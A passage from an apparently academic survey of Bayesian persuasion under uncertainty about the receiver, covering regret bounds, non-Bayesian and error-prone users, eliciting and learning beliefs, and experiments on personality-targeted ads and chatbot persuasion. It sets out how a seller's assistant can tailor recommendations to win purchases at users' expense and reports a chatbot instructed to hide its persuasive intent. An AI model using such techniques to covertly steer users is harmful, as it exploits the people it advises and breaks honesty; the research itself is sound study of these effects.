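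Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, study a sender who knows the receiver's prior but not what the receiver has learned since. A bond rating agency, for example, doesn't know which news reports an investor has read. If the sender can't rule out any private source and wants the best worst-case result, it can do no better than to reveal everything. The receiver may already know the truth, and then nothing the sender says makes a difference. So no policy can guarantee more than the sender gets from a fully informed receiver, and revealing everything guarantees that much.

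For Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, this means 30 convictions in every 100 cases instead of 60. He can guarantee those 30 because a judge who starts from the correct prior and reasons correctly never becomes certain of something false, so proof of guilt still convinces her. But Kosterina's judge may have been certain of the wrong thing from the start, so proof might not convince her.

Knowing even one fact about an audience can greatly raise the share of people a persuader is guaranteed to win over. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2023) considers a politician who knows the average of voters' thresholds but not how they vary. A voter's threshold is how likely a program must seem to work before the voter approves it. Suppose voters give a welfare program a one in three chance of working, and their average threshold is 1/4. The politician's best policy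 spreads voters' posteriors, their beliefs after hearing from the politician, evenly between 0 and 2/3. Under Sapiro-Gheiler's formula, at least 62.5% of voters approve, however their thresholds are distributed around that average. If the politician didn't know the average, every voter might demand certainty, so no approval would be guaranteed.

### The most that ignorance can cost

Worst-case planning can sacrifice a lot to protect against receivers who may be very rare, so Babichenko and colleagues prefer regret. Regret also measures more directly how much a profile could help the persuader.

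In *Persuasion without Priors*, Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025) combine the receiver's prior and threshold into a single number they call optimism, which is the same as the limit on x in the shoe example. They show that a sender that knows how often its product is good can always keep its regret to 1/e (about 0.368) or less. It does this with a range of recommendations, each strong enough for receivers above a certain level of optimism.

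For the shoe that suits 30% of runners, the smallest regret is exactly 1/e, or about 0.37, if the runners' limits can be anything from 0 to 1. So knowing the runners' types can't add more than 37 percentage points to sales, whatever the mix of runners. If the assistant knows that all the limits lie between 0.25 and 0.667, the smallest regret falls to 0.227.

If the sender also doesn't know how often its product is good, the bound rises to 0.567. Regret is then highest when skeptical customers tend to be offered good products and optimistic customers bad ones. But if the sender knows exactly how optimistic the receiver is, it has no regret, even when it knows nothing about how often the product is good, because the best x depends only on the receiver.

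Babichenko and colleagues study unknown preferences when the sender and the receiver share a prior. If the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states, the smallest regret is again at most 1/e, however many states there are. It is lower when the best state is likely. For example, if 90% of products are of the best kind, the regret is 0.095. If the sender doesn't know the ranking, the regret is 0.5 with two states and at least 1 − 2/√n with n states, which means at least 0.8 with 100 states.

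Suppose a shop sells mystery boxes that each contain one of 100 books, all equally likely. A particular reader would find 90 of them slightly disappointing, love one and detest nine. If the shop knows which is which, it can tell the reader whenever the box contains none of the nine. If the reader loves the one book enough, they buy 91% of the time. A shop that doesn't know the reader's taste can't tell the loved book from the detested ones. Almost any message it sends either leaves a detested book possible or rules out the loved one, so the reader refuses to buy.

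A profile that records what a user likes can thus be far more useful than one that records how hard the user is to convince. Knowing a user's tastes adds little for air purifiers and running shoes, since everybody prefers a purifier that works and a shoe that fits, but it can add much more for books, holidays and political causes. Parakhonyak and Sobolev show that not knowing the receiver's prior can hurt the sender just as much when there are many states. Their bound returns to 1/e if the sender, with or without knowledge of the receiver, may only recommend everything above a quality cutoff.

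### When the sender is only slightly unsure

Uncertainty about the runner's limit can also make the assistant more truthful. If a shoe suits 10% of runners and a runner's limit is 0.5, an assistant that knows the limit recommends the shoe in half of the cases where it doesn't suit the runner. If the assistant knows only that the limit is between 0.4 and 0.6, Parakhonyak and Sobolev's formula for the smallest regret has it recommend the shoe in an average of 43% of those cases. It stays lower because exceeding the limit loses every sale, while staying below it loses only a few.

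If the limit could be anything from 0 to 1, however, the average x rises to 0.59. A policy cautious enough for the most skeptical runners would now lose too many sales among the other runners, so the assistant gambles that the runner is easier to convince. A user who wants honest advice from such an assistant may therefore do better hiding a little than hiding everything.

Very small gaps in knowledge usually reduce the sender's success only slightly, provided the sender allows for them. Suppose the prosecutor's judge may have privately learned something that moved her probability of guilt from 0.3 to somewhere between 0.28 and 0.32. If it has fallen even to 0.299, the investigation that was ideal for 0.3 never gets a conviction. An investigation designed for a judge at 0.28 gets 57 convictions in every 100 cases instead of 60, whatever the judge has learned within that range. Hu and Weng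 prove that this loss approaches zero as the receiver's possible private information does, and that any exception requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) proves a similar result for preferences, with any finite number of states and actions. A sender that knows the receiver's payoffs to within a tiny margin generically does almost as well as one that knows them exactly, under either the worst-case or the regret standard.

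One constructed exception involves a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. She influences what a recruiter learns by suggesting whom to ask for references. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short-term contract, or offer a long-term contract, which are worth 0, 0.1, and 1 to her, respectively. He would rather reject an unqualified candidate, and he is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified one.

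If he likes the long-term contract at least as much, she can reveal the truth and get that contract half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. If he likes it even slightly less, he never offers it, whatever he believes about her, and she gets less than 0.1. An arbitrarily small difference in his preferences therefore reduces her expected payoff by more than four fifths.

The two standards also lead to very different choices. A candidate who plans for the worst case ignores the long-term contract and maximizes her chance of the short-term one. Two thirds of the time, the references she arranges leave the recruiter 75% sure of her, which is just enough for a short-term offer, and her average payoff is 0.067. Revealing the truth would give her 0.05 if the recruiter prefers the short-term contract, so her caution gains her 0.017 in that case, but it loses her 0.43 if he doesn't. Under the regret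 standard, revealing the truth is clearly better than this, though some other policy may be better still.

### Users who don't follow Bayes' rule

A sender may know a user's prior and threshold and still misjudge how the user will respond to evidence. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) show in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the standard method still works for receivers who behave as if they distorted the correct posterior in a fixed way. As in the example of the judge, the sender graphs its payoff against the correct posterior, but it calculates that payoff from the action the receiver would take after the distortion. The string stretched over this graph again gives the sender's best result.

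One of their examples is a model by the economist David Grether. In a simple version, the receiver raises the strength of the evidence to a power b:

posterior odds = prior odds × (strength of evidence)^b

A receiver with b = 1 follows Bayes' rule. A receiver underreacts to evidence if b is below 1 and overreacts if b is above 1.

In this example, a hopeful runner has a prior of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, and the shoe actually suits 30% of runners. The prior odds are 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and a recommendation has a strength of 1/x. For the runner to reach a posterior of 0.5, which means odds of 1, (1/x)^b must be at least 1.5, so x can be at most (2/3)^(1/b). The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption that a shoe is worth £50 more than its price if it fits and £50 less if it doesn't.

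| b | Highest x that works | Purchase rate if the assistant knows b | Purchase rate if it assumes Bayes' rule | Runner's average gain if it knows b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.611 | 0 | −£0.56 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.767 | −£8.33 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.767 | −£13.58 |

An assistant that wrongly assumes the runner is Bayesian sells nothing if b is 0.5, but if b is 2, its purchase rate is only about 10 percentage points below the best possible. If half of the hopeful runners have a b of 0.5 and half a b of 2, the best single policy is x = 0.444. Knowing each runner's b raises the purchase rate from 0.611 to 0.741, a gain of 0.130, which is nearly as much as the gain from knowing the priors in the earlier example. The runners who underreact lose much less money than those who overreact. In a similar model of a firm and a customer, de Clippel and Zhang also find that a bias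 against the product can leave the customer better off.

It can be hard to tell from someone's purchases whether they have a low prior or underreact to evidence. A Bayesian with a prior of about 0.31 and a threshold of 0.5 has the same limit, 0.444, as the hopeful runner with b = 0.5. But if a higher price raises both thresholds to 0.6, the Bayesian's limit falls to 0.296 and the hopeful runner's to 0.198. An assistant that had mistaken one for the other would then lose sales, even though its profile had correctly predicted every purchase before the price changed.

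People who reason badly aren't necessarily easier to persuade. A sender does best with a receiver who adopts any belief it suggests, and worst with one who never learns anything. De Clippel and Zhang prove that between these extremes, for any two rules for updating beliefs in a broad class that includes Bayes' rule, which one makes a receiver easier to persuade depends on the payoffs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) concludes from this that no single model of distorted reasoning yields the best strategy in every setting.

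How a sender divides up its evidence can also matter. Ana, who moves only halfway to the correct posterior, went from 20% to 50% when she saw two favorable laboratory reports together. If she sees them one at a time, she goes first to 35% and then to about 52%. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would end at 80% either way. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that a sender can gain from giving information in stages in several standard settings if the receiver distorts posteriors, but never if the receiver is Bayesian. A chatbot that knows how its user reasons could therefore gain from spreading its evidence over a conversation.

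### Users who choose with error

Other users update correctly but don't always act on what they believe. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, model a receiver who usually picks the better option but makes mistakes, particularly when the options are close in value. The probability of buying is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × expected gain from buying))

If β is 0, the receiver tosses a coin. The higher β is, the fewer mistakes the receiver makes.

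A policy that brings a customer exactly to the threshold works badly here, because buying and not buying are then equally attractive and only half of the customers who get a recommendation buy. The sender should make its recommendations more convincing, and Feng and colleagues prove that the best policy reveals more information the more mistakes the receiver makes. The sender should also disclose exactly how poor each rejected product is. Error-prone customers sometimes buy a product that falls just short of the threshold, and they are more likely to do so if they know it isn't one of the worst.

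Suppose the sender doesn't know how error-prone the receiver is and cares only about making a sale. If it follows the second piece of advice and otherwise designs its policy for a receiver who makes no mistakes, learning β can at most double its sales. This limit doesn't hold if the sender also cares which customers buy, as a shop does if it earns less on shoes that are returned. For some payoffs, the sender may then get only a tiny fraction of what it would get if it knew β, even with just two states.

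### Interpreting facts the user already knows

So far the sender has persuaded people with new evidence, but it can also offer a new explanation of facts they already know. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study a sender who proposes an interpretation of past data. They assume that receivers find an interpretation more compelling the better it explains the data, given their priors.

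Say a runner knows that several friends like the shoe. The runner thinks there was a 50% chance that they would, whether or not the shoe suits the runner, so their opinions don't change how likely the runner thinks it is to suit. The assistant suggests that the friends run in the same way as the runner. It claims that they would certainly like the shoe if it suited the runner, and that there would be only a one in six chance of this if it didn't.

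For a hopeful runner with a prior of 0.4, the facts have a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5 under this explanation. It fits the facts as well as the runner's own explanation, so the runner can accept it, and the posterior is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. For a doubtful runner with a prior of 0.2, the probability is only 0.33. The explanation then fits the facts less well than the runner's own, so the runner rejects it.

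The assistant could make its story more plausible to the doubtful runner by raising the one in six to three in eight. The doubtful runner would then accept it and move from 20% to 40%, but the hopeful runner would reach only 64%. A hopeful runner who needed to be 70% sure before buying would not buy.

The calculation illustrates what Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a trade-off between fit and movement. By Bayes' rule, the posterior can't be higher than the prior divided by the probability that the explanation gives to the facts, so an explanation that makes the facts look inevitable leaves beliefs unchanged. Because the best compromise depends on the receiver, they find that a persuader facing several receivers does better with tailored, private messages. They also find that competing persuaders tend to drive each other to explanations that fit the facts too well to change anyone's mind.

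A persuader may not need to know which facts the receiver has, though. Aina studies a sender who offers several interpretations in advance, without controlling or knowing what the receiver will observe. For example, a shoe salesman could tell a customer that stiffness on the first run is a sign of good support and softness is a sign of good cushioning, so that either observation would count in the shoe's favor.

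## Asking, observing and learning what a user believes

The shoe shop's assistant sells to 62.1% of runners if it knows who is doubtful and who is hopeful, and to 47.5% if it doesn't. To find out, it could ask the runners, observe something they can't easily fake, test a simulation of them, or watch what they buy. These methods aren't equally valuable, because runners can choose what to say and what to buy.

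### Why an honest answer costs the user

Suppose the assistant asks runners how likely the shoe is to suit them, and they know how it will use their answers. It will recommend an unsuitable shoe with probability x = 0.25 if they sound doubtful and x = 0.667 if they sound hopeful. A runner who buys the shoe gets a payoff of +1 if it suits them and −1 if it doesn't, and a runner who doesn't buy gets 0.

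A hopeful runner, whose prior is 0.4, expects 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.667 = 0 from answering honestly. Pretending to be doubtful raises this to 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. So hopeful runners will claim to be doubtful, and the assistant will sell to 47.5% of runners, the same share as if it had never asked.

A better pair of offers might make honesty worthwhile. Let y be the probability that the assistant recommends a shoe that suits the runner, and x the probability that it recommends one that doesn't. It can set both separately for runners who say they are doubtful (d) and for those who say they are hopeful (h). The offers have to meet three conditions:

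- Hopeful runners answer honestly: 0.4y_h − 0.6x_h ≥ 0.4y_d − 0.6x_d
- Doubtful runners answer honestly: 0.2y_d − 0.8x_d ≥ 0.2y_h − 0.8x_h
- Doubtful runners follow the recommendation: 0.2y_d − 0.8x_d ≥ 0

If doubtful runners get their best offer, with y_d = 1 and x_d = 0.25, a hopeful runner can get 0.25 by lying. The first condition therefore requires the offer for telling the truth to be worth at least as much. Even with y_h = 1, that means x_h can't exceed 0.25, so the two offers are the same.

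The assistant could make lying less attractive by giving doubtful runners fewer recommendations. If it withheld one in ten of those recommendations, its sales to doubtful runners would fall by 4.75 percentage points. It could then be a little more lenient with hopeful runners, but its sales to them would rise by only 2.9 points. With equal numbers of each type, the loss would exceed the gain, so the best result from asking is 0.475, compared with 0.621 from observing the runners' types.

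A hopeful runner expects 0.25 when the assistant can't observe types, and loses it when the assistant can. This amount is the information rent. At £50 per unit, it is £12.50 by the runner's own overoptimistic estimate, while the true figure, calculated earlier, is £6.25.

### When asking can't help, and when it can

Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the shoe shop's problem is general. In their model, the receiver chooses between acting and not acting, payoffs are linear in the state, and only the receiver knows their own threshold. The sender may offer a menu of signaling policies, however elaborate, and let each receiver pick one. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single policy for everyone can always produce the same result for the sender and for every type of receiver.

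The receivers in their model share a prior and have different thresholds, but the runners fit the model too, because a doubtful runner behaves just like someone who accepts the assistant's figure of 30% and has a threshold of 63%, and a hopeful runner like someone who accepts it and has a threshold of 39%.

The proof treats the receiver's type as how much the receiver gives up by acting. The value of each item on the menu falls in a straight line as this amount rises, and each type picks the item that is best for it. A graph of each type's payoff is therefore the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is a convex curve. The curve lies between what receivers would get with no information and what they would get with full information. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single policy can produce any convex curve between those limits. The slope of the curve gives the probability that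 each type acts, so the single policy also gives the sender the same result as the menu.

They apply this to a government that decides which media outlets to allow. The best censorship policy is the same whether citizens have to pick one outlet or can follow all of them.

Kolotilin and colleagues show in the supplement to their paper that asking can help when the receiver has more than two options. Suppose the shop sells a basic and a premium shoe but makes money only on the premium one. The fit is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Flexible runners gain from buying the basic shoe if the fit is above 0.35, and from upgrading to the premium one if it is above 0.7. For picky runners, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 0.8. In each case, the gain is the amount by which the fit exceeds the cutoff.

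If most runners are picky, the best single policy is to recommend the premium shoe whenever the fit is at least 0.6. The average fit is then 0.8, which is just enough for picky runners, and 40% of each group buy the premium shoe.

Now let runners choose between two kinds of advice:

- **Version A** recommends the premium shoe if the fit is at least 0.52, and also tells runners when the fit is between 0.35 and 0.5.
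- **Version B** recommends the premium shoe if the fit is at least 0.6, and also tells runners when the fit is between 0.52 and 0.6.

Flexible runners slightly prefer version A. It recommends the premium shoe too leniently for them, but they can learn from it when the basic shoe is worth buying. Picky runners do equally well with either version, so they are willing to choose version B. Flexible runners now buy the premium shoe 48% of the time, and picky runners still buy it 40% of the time.

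If 60% of runners are picky, asking runners their type raises premium sales from 40% to 43.2%. Sales would reach 48% if the shop could observe each runner's type, so asking achieves two fifths of the gain from observing. The shop gets honest answers by giving runners useful information in return. But this works only if nobody sees both versions. A flexible runner with a second account could combine them and would go back to buying the premium shoe 40% of the time.

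All this assumes that users know how the assistant will use their answers and care enough to lie. If they answer honestly out of habit, the assistant can learn as much about their beliefs by asking as by observing them.

### Questioning a simulation instead

A company may be able to avoid the problem by questioning a model of the customer instead. Harris and colleagues study a sender that can query a simulation of the receiver before choosing its policy. Each query specifies a policy and a message, and the simulation returns whether the receiver would act on that message. A hopeful runner would benefit from denying that a recommendation with x = 0.5 would persuade them, but an accurate simulation would return the true answer, and this one query would earn the shop the full 0.146.

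With more types, one query isn't enough. Each query only divides the types at one point in their ranking from easiest to hardest to convince. In an example that Harris and colleagues give, users have a threshold of 0.5, and their priors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. These groups make up 20%, 1%, 39%, 20% and 20% of users. Unlike the runners, these users have accurate priors, so the product suits half of those with a prior of 0.5, and so on. The purchase rates work out as follows:

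| What the sender can do | Best purchase rate | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 0.396 | 0% |
| One query | 0.481 | 51% |
| Two queries | 0.561 | 99% |
| Observe the type | 0.562 | 100% |

Without a query, the sender does best with a policy just strict enough to convince users at 0.2, which leaves those at 0.1 unconvinced. The best single query separates the top three groups from the bottom two, so the sender can be more lenient with the top three and strict enough with the bottom two to convince them all.

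The second query depends on the result of the first. If the user is in the lower part, the sender separates 0.2 from 0.1. If the user is in the upper part, it separates 0.5 from 0.3 and 0.4. It still can't tell 0.3 from 0.4, but this hardly matters because so few users are at 0.4.

K queries can sort users into at most 2^K groups, which takes 2^K − 1 dividing points. The paper's algorithm first finds the best set of dividing points and then searches through them, starting from the middle. Choosing each query for its immediate benefit can be a mistake. With four types and two queries, the first query should split the types two and two, even if another split would raise sales more at that stage, because no other split guarantees that the second query can identify the user's type.

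A simulation's usefulness depends on its accuracy. If it predicted correctly for 80% of runners, it would help the shoe shop as much as the 80%-accurate profile described earlier, which yielded less than half the full gain.

### Learning from what people buy

Purchases also reveal beliefs. In *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, Li and Lin (2025) consider a platform that deals with a long series of new customers who share a prior the platform doesn't know. Their example is a dating site that has just entered Boston, where users know more than the site about how good their matches are likely to be.

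The platform can find the prior by binary search. Suppose the shoe assistant knows only that its customers' limit on x is between 0 and 1. It starts with x = 0.5. If a runner who gets a recommendation buys, the limit is at least 0.5, and the assistant tries 0.75 next. If the runner doesn't buy, it tries 0.25. Each recommendation halves the remaining range, so after ten recommendations the assistant knows the limit to within about 0.001. To be safe, it can then use the lowest value in that range.

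Li and Lin show that with binary search, the total regret over T customers grows in proportion to log T, and that no method can guarantee slower growth in general. If the platform instead estimated the prior by counting how often each state occurs, its regret would grow at least as fast as the square root of T. Going from a thousand customers to a million would then multiply the total regret by more than 30, while with binary search it would only double.

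If customers have just two options, such as buying or not buying, regret can grow as slowly as log log T. Overshooting the limit costs the shop far more than undershooting it, so after a rough search the assistant does better to raise x in small steps than to keep halving the range.

This method gives the shop the right generic policy for a new market, but to learn one person's prior, the shop has to deal with that person repeatedly.

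### Users who mislead on purpose

A returning customer has a reason to hide what they believe. Suppose a hopeful runner gets a recommendation with x = 0.5. Buying is worth 0.14 to them on average, but if they refuse, the assistant may conclude that they are doubtful. If it does, they would expect 0.25 from each later visit instead of 0.

Li and Lin (2025) study this problem in *Learning to Design Information*. In one of their examples, a company sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text it processes. The company has an internal estimate of whether the model can handle a request, but wants the customer to go ahead either way. It doesn't know how likely the customer thinks success is, and the customer can act more skeptical than they are to get franker advice later.

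Their solution is to make lying pay off too late to be worthwhile. After each informative choice, the sender keeps its policy the same for m more periods and ignores whatever the user does in that time. Only then does it update the policy. Let γ be the user's discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. If no single period is worth more than 1 to the user, the most they can gain by lying is

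γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a wait of 50 periods, this is less than 0.05, so the runner who would give up 0.14 by refusing to buy has no reason to refuse. Users who are almost indifferent between buying and not buying may still mislead the sender, but that causes only a small error in the estimate.

The sender needs about log T tests, and the wait after each one also has to grow with log T. Total regret is therefore of order (log T)², and average regret per period is of order (log T)²/T, which approaches zero as T grows.

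The same rate holds for Li and Lin's second algorithm, which learns to do nearly as well as a sender that already knows the user's belief and threatens to stop giving useful information if the user ignores a recommendation. This benchmark is more demanding because, in a long relationship, a sender that knows the belief can sometimes use such threats to do better than it would by repeating the best one-off policy.

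Waiting doesn't deter a user who cares as much about the distant future as about today. Li and Lin prove that no learning method can guarantee that average regret disappears against such users. They do this by reducing the problem to one of asking. A user who always behaves like a doubtful runner gets the same treatment as one who claims to be doubtful, so every learning method amounts to a menu from which users choose by how they act. Using the same payoffs of +1 and −1, they show that any such menu loses at least 1/16 of a sale per period for some prior.

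Most users fall somewhere in between. By the same argument, with a user whose γ is 0.99, the assistant loses at least about six sales in total in the worst case, however long the relationship lasts. It can recover from that if it talks to the same person for years, but probably not if it sells them a car every five years.

### Users with information of their own

Learning is slower when customers also consult a source that the seller can't see. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, the seller works out what a review site tells customers by varying the strength of its own messages. If the shoe assistant gradually makes its recommendations less convincing, at some point everyone who has read a bad review stops buying, and the purchase rate drops suddenly. As the recommendations weaken further, people who have read mixed reviews stop too. The point at which each drop occurs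 shows how much that kind of review affects people, and the size of the drop shows how common it is.

The paper's method has a total regret of roughly T^(3/4) over T customers, so the seller needs about 16 times as many customers to halve its average regret. Computing the final policy can also take impractically long.

### Who gains from a better-informed sender

In the shoe example, the shop gains at the expense of hopeful runners. But when the two sides want the same thing, asking works as well as observing. A reader who likes thrillers has no reason to tell a library's assistant that they prefer poetry, and both are better off if the assistant knows. Kolotilin and colleagues also find, for a common class of cases, that a sender discloses more as its interests come closer to the receiver's.

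Users can gain when a sender knows their tastes, even if the sender only wants a sale. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2020) shows this for a sender that can describe only one of a product's features. Ski resorts on Facebook, for instance, advertise family activities to parents and parties to younger users. A resort that knows a user's tastes can pick the feature that the user will like more, instead of picking one at random.

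Suppose a resort has two features, each worth anything from £0 to £100 to a user, with all values equally likely. The user learns that one of them is worth £80. If the resort chose at random which feature to reveal, the other is worth £50 on average. If the resort revealed the better one, the other must be worth less than £80, so it is worth £40 on average. Hoffmann and colleagues call users who make this adjustment *wary*. The table gives the results when the user's best alternative is worth £100 or £60, with gains measured relative to taking that alternative.

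| Feature the resort describes | Sales (£100 alternative) | User's average gain | Sales (£60 alternative) | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random one | 50% | £12.50 | 90% | £40.50 |
| The better one, to a wary user | 56% | £14.81 | 84% | £43.20 |
| The better one, to an unwary user | 75% | £12.50 | 99% | £40.50 |

Wary users gain in both cases because they can infer something about the other feature from the better one. Hoffmann and colleagues prove this for many common distributions of tastes, including the normal distribution, but wary users lose under some others. Unwary users overestimate the resort and choose it too often, but they also miss fewer good offers. The two effects cancel out when values are evenly spread.

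The result differs from the shoe example because the resort can describe only one feature, however much it knows, and its knowledge makes the choice of feature more informative. The shoe assistant could already reveal as much as it liked, so knowing the runner's type only helped it to reveal less.

The resort doesn't always benefit. When the alternative is worth only £60, the resort's sales to wary users fall from 90% to 84%. It would do better to promise not to collect data, but users who can't check have no reason to believe this, because if they did, the resort could raise its sales to 99% by breaking the promise.

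A law that requires consent can make such a promise credible, since users will notice if the resort never asks for it. The resort then has no data and describes a random feature, so a law meant to protect users lowers the wary user's average gain from £43.20 to £40.50. This problem goes away with enough similar competitors, because users then tend to have good alternatives and each seller prefers to be well informed.

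Personalized prices can leave unwary users worse off. Suppose a resort with no competitors charges each user exactly how much more they think it is worth to them than their £100 alternative. Wary users then break even, while unwary users overestimate the resort's value and lose £8.33 on average. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that requiring consent helps users only if competition is weak or lopsided, users are unwary, and firms can set personal prices.

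Some evidence suggests that users of AI assistants are unwary. In the e-book experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to hide that it was trying to persuade. That version was less effective than the one without the instruction, but 40.7% of readers still chose a sponsored book. In every version that tried to persuade, many more readers were influenced than noticed the attempt, and warning them openly didn't cancel the effect. These chatbots had no profiles of their readers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would allow for an assistant that picks its arguments using what it knows about them. But people who overlook a sales pitch seem unlikely to make the finer adjustment from £50 to £40.

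## Experiments and field tests with single personalized messages

A sender that sends only one message can't ask questions first or adjust to the reply, so any advantage from personalization has to come from what it already knows about the receiver. Advertisements, fundraising posts and most replies on social media work this way, and researchers were testing personalized versions of them well before chatbots became common. In most of these experiments, the sender knew something about the receiver's personality or demographics, but not what the receiver believed before getting the message.

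### Personality targeting on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted people by their Likes, the pages and topics they had marked as interesting. A database of users' Likes and answers to personality questionnaires showed which Likes went with which traits. Fans of the science fiction series "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted. The researchers therefore guessed each person's personality from a single Like.

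The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women. Some ads were meant for introverts and others for extraverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to both groups. The second promoted a crossword app to 84,000 people, with ads meant for people high or low in openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the campaign totals.

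| Product and audience | Ads meant for this audience | Ads meant for the opposite audience |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Cosmetics, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw ads matched to their personality were 54% more likely to buy than women who saw ads meant for the opposite type. For the app, the figure was 31%. These percentages compare matched ads with mismatched ones, but a sender that knew nothing about personality would use whichever ad did best on average.

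For cosmetics, the better single set of ads to show everyone would have been the introvert ads, which sold to 13.6 women per 100,000 across both audiences. Ads matched to personality sold to 15.1, so by this measure knowing personality added 1.5 purchases per 100,000, a gain of 11%. The whole gain comes from the extraverts, who bought at a rate of 14.4 per 100,000 with matched ads and 11.4 with introvert ads, a difference that could be chance.

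For the crossword app, knowing people's openness added nothing. The ads meant for people low in openness did much better than the other ads with that audience and at least as well with other people, so the app's maker could have shown them to everyone.

Only the third campaign included a standard ad. A company was already advertising a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, and the researchers worked out that this audience was introverted on average. Their own ad ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?") led 374 people per 100,000 to install the game, about 15% more than the 324 for the company's usual ad, which promised intense action. Their ad might simply have been better, and if extraverts would have liked it just as much, the company didn't need to know anyone's personality to benefit from it. Matz and colleagues report supplementary evidence that a better ad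 isn't the whole explanation.

### Who actually sees the ad

In 2018, Eckles and colleagues raised a different problem. Facebook's software helps decide who sees each ad by holding an auction among the ads aimed at a user. The result depends on both what each advertiser will pay and how the software predicts the user will respond. Two ads can therefore reach different people even if the advertiser asks for the same audience. Suppose the software showed the introvert ads mostly to Stargate fans who often buy cosmetics, and the extravert ads mostly to those who seldom do. The introvert ads would then sell more to Stargate fans even if their content made no difference.

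Matz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software can distort field studies, but thought it unlikely to explain their results. Their argument has some merit, because if the software had only found keener buyers for one set of ads, that set would have looked better with both audiences. To produce the cosmetics result, it would have had to find keener introverts for the introvert ads and keener extraverts for the extravert ads. That is still possible, since the software is designed to predict who will respond to which ad. Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the findings refuted the case for psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

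*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examines how common the problem is, using 181,890 tests in which advertisers on Facebook and Meta's other platforms compared two or more versions of a campaign. Most of the researchers work for Meta, so they could compare the audiences on 86 characteristics, including the numbers Meta uses to predict responses to ads. A quarter of these comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, the audiences matched. In those tests, the software selects both groups in the same way and withholds the ad from one group only at the last moment.

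These tests date from 2025, so they can't show what happened in the earlier campaigns. But they suggest that advertisers can avoid most of the problem by giving every version the same audience, budget, bidding and placement settings. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests that did so, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all their conditions.

Advertisers may not mind this, because they want to know which campaign will earn more, whatever the reason. But even a generic ad on Facebook is already targeted, because the platform uses what it knows about users to choose who sees it. Personalized wording has to add to the effect of that targeting.

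### Early experiments with language models

In 2017, tailoring an ad to several kinds of people meant writing several ads. Language models can write a version for every reader at almost no cost, but the first experiments gave conflicting results on whether this helps.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalized ones. Their four studies, with seven sub-studies, had 1,788 participants. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), however, found no clear advantage over generic messages when they used a language model for political microtargeting, which means tailoring political messages to individuals or small groups. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, cite both results and call the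 evidence mixed.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports evidence from four UK studies that personalization makes political ads more persuasive. In the first two, 440 and 804 people each rated how persuasive ten real political Facebook ads seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model had scored each ad by how much it should appeal to people high in openness, and participants filled in a questionnaire about their openness. For every standard deviation by which the ad's score differed from the reader's, the rating fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other.

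These two studies can't separate the effect of an ad's style from the effect of the cause it promotes. If people high in openness tend to support certain causes, and ads for those causes score high in openness, readers will prefer "matching" ads because they already agree with them. The other two studies, with about 800 people each, handle this better because GPT-3 or ChatGPT rewrote each ad in two versions, one for each end of the openness scale, and every participant saw one of the two at random. The effect shrank to 0.01 points with GPT-3, which was not statistically significant, and to 0.03 points with ChatGPT.

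Simchon and colleagues ran a simulation to show what such small effects could mean for an election. They estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. They count people as persuaded if their rating of the ad rises above the middle of the scale, which is much less than changing a vote. The study also had no generic version of the rewritten ads, so the comparison is again between better and worse matches.

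*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) later examined the same kind of ads and found that warning people about the targeting doesn't remove its effect. Open warnings also failed to protect the e-book readers described earlier.

Ratings like these may overstate a message's real effect, as Hölbling and colleagues warned. Simchon and colleagues defend the ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and measures of their attitudes or intentions. At that correlation, the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those measures.

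### Personalized ads and better ads

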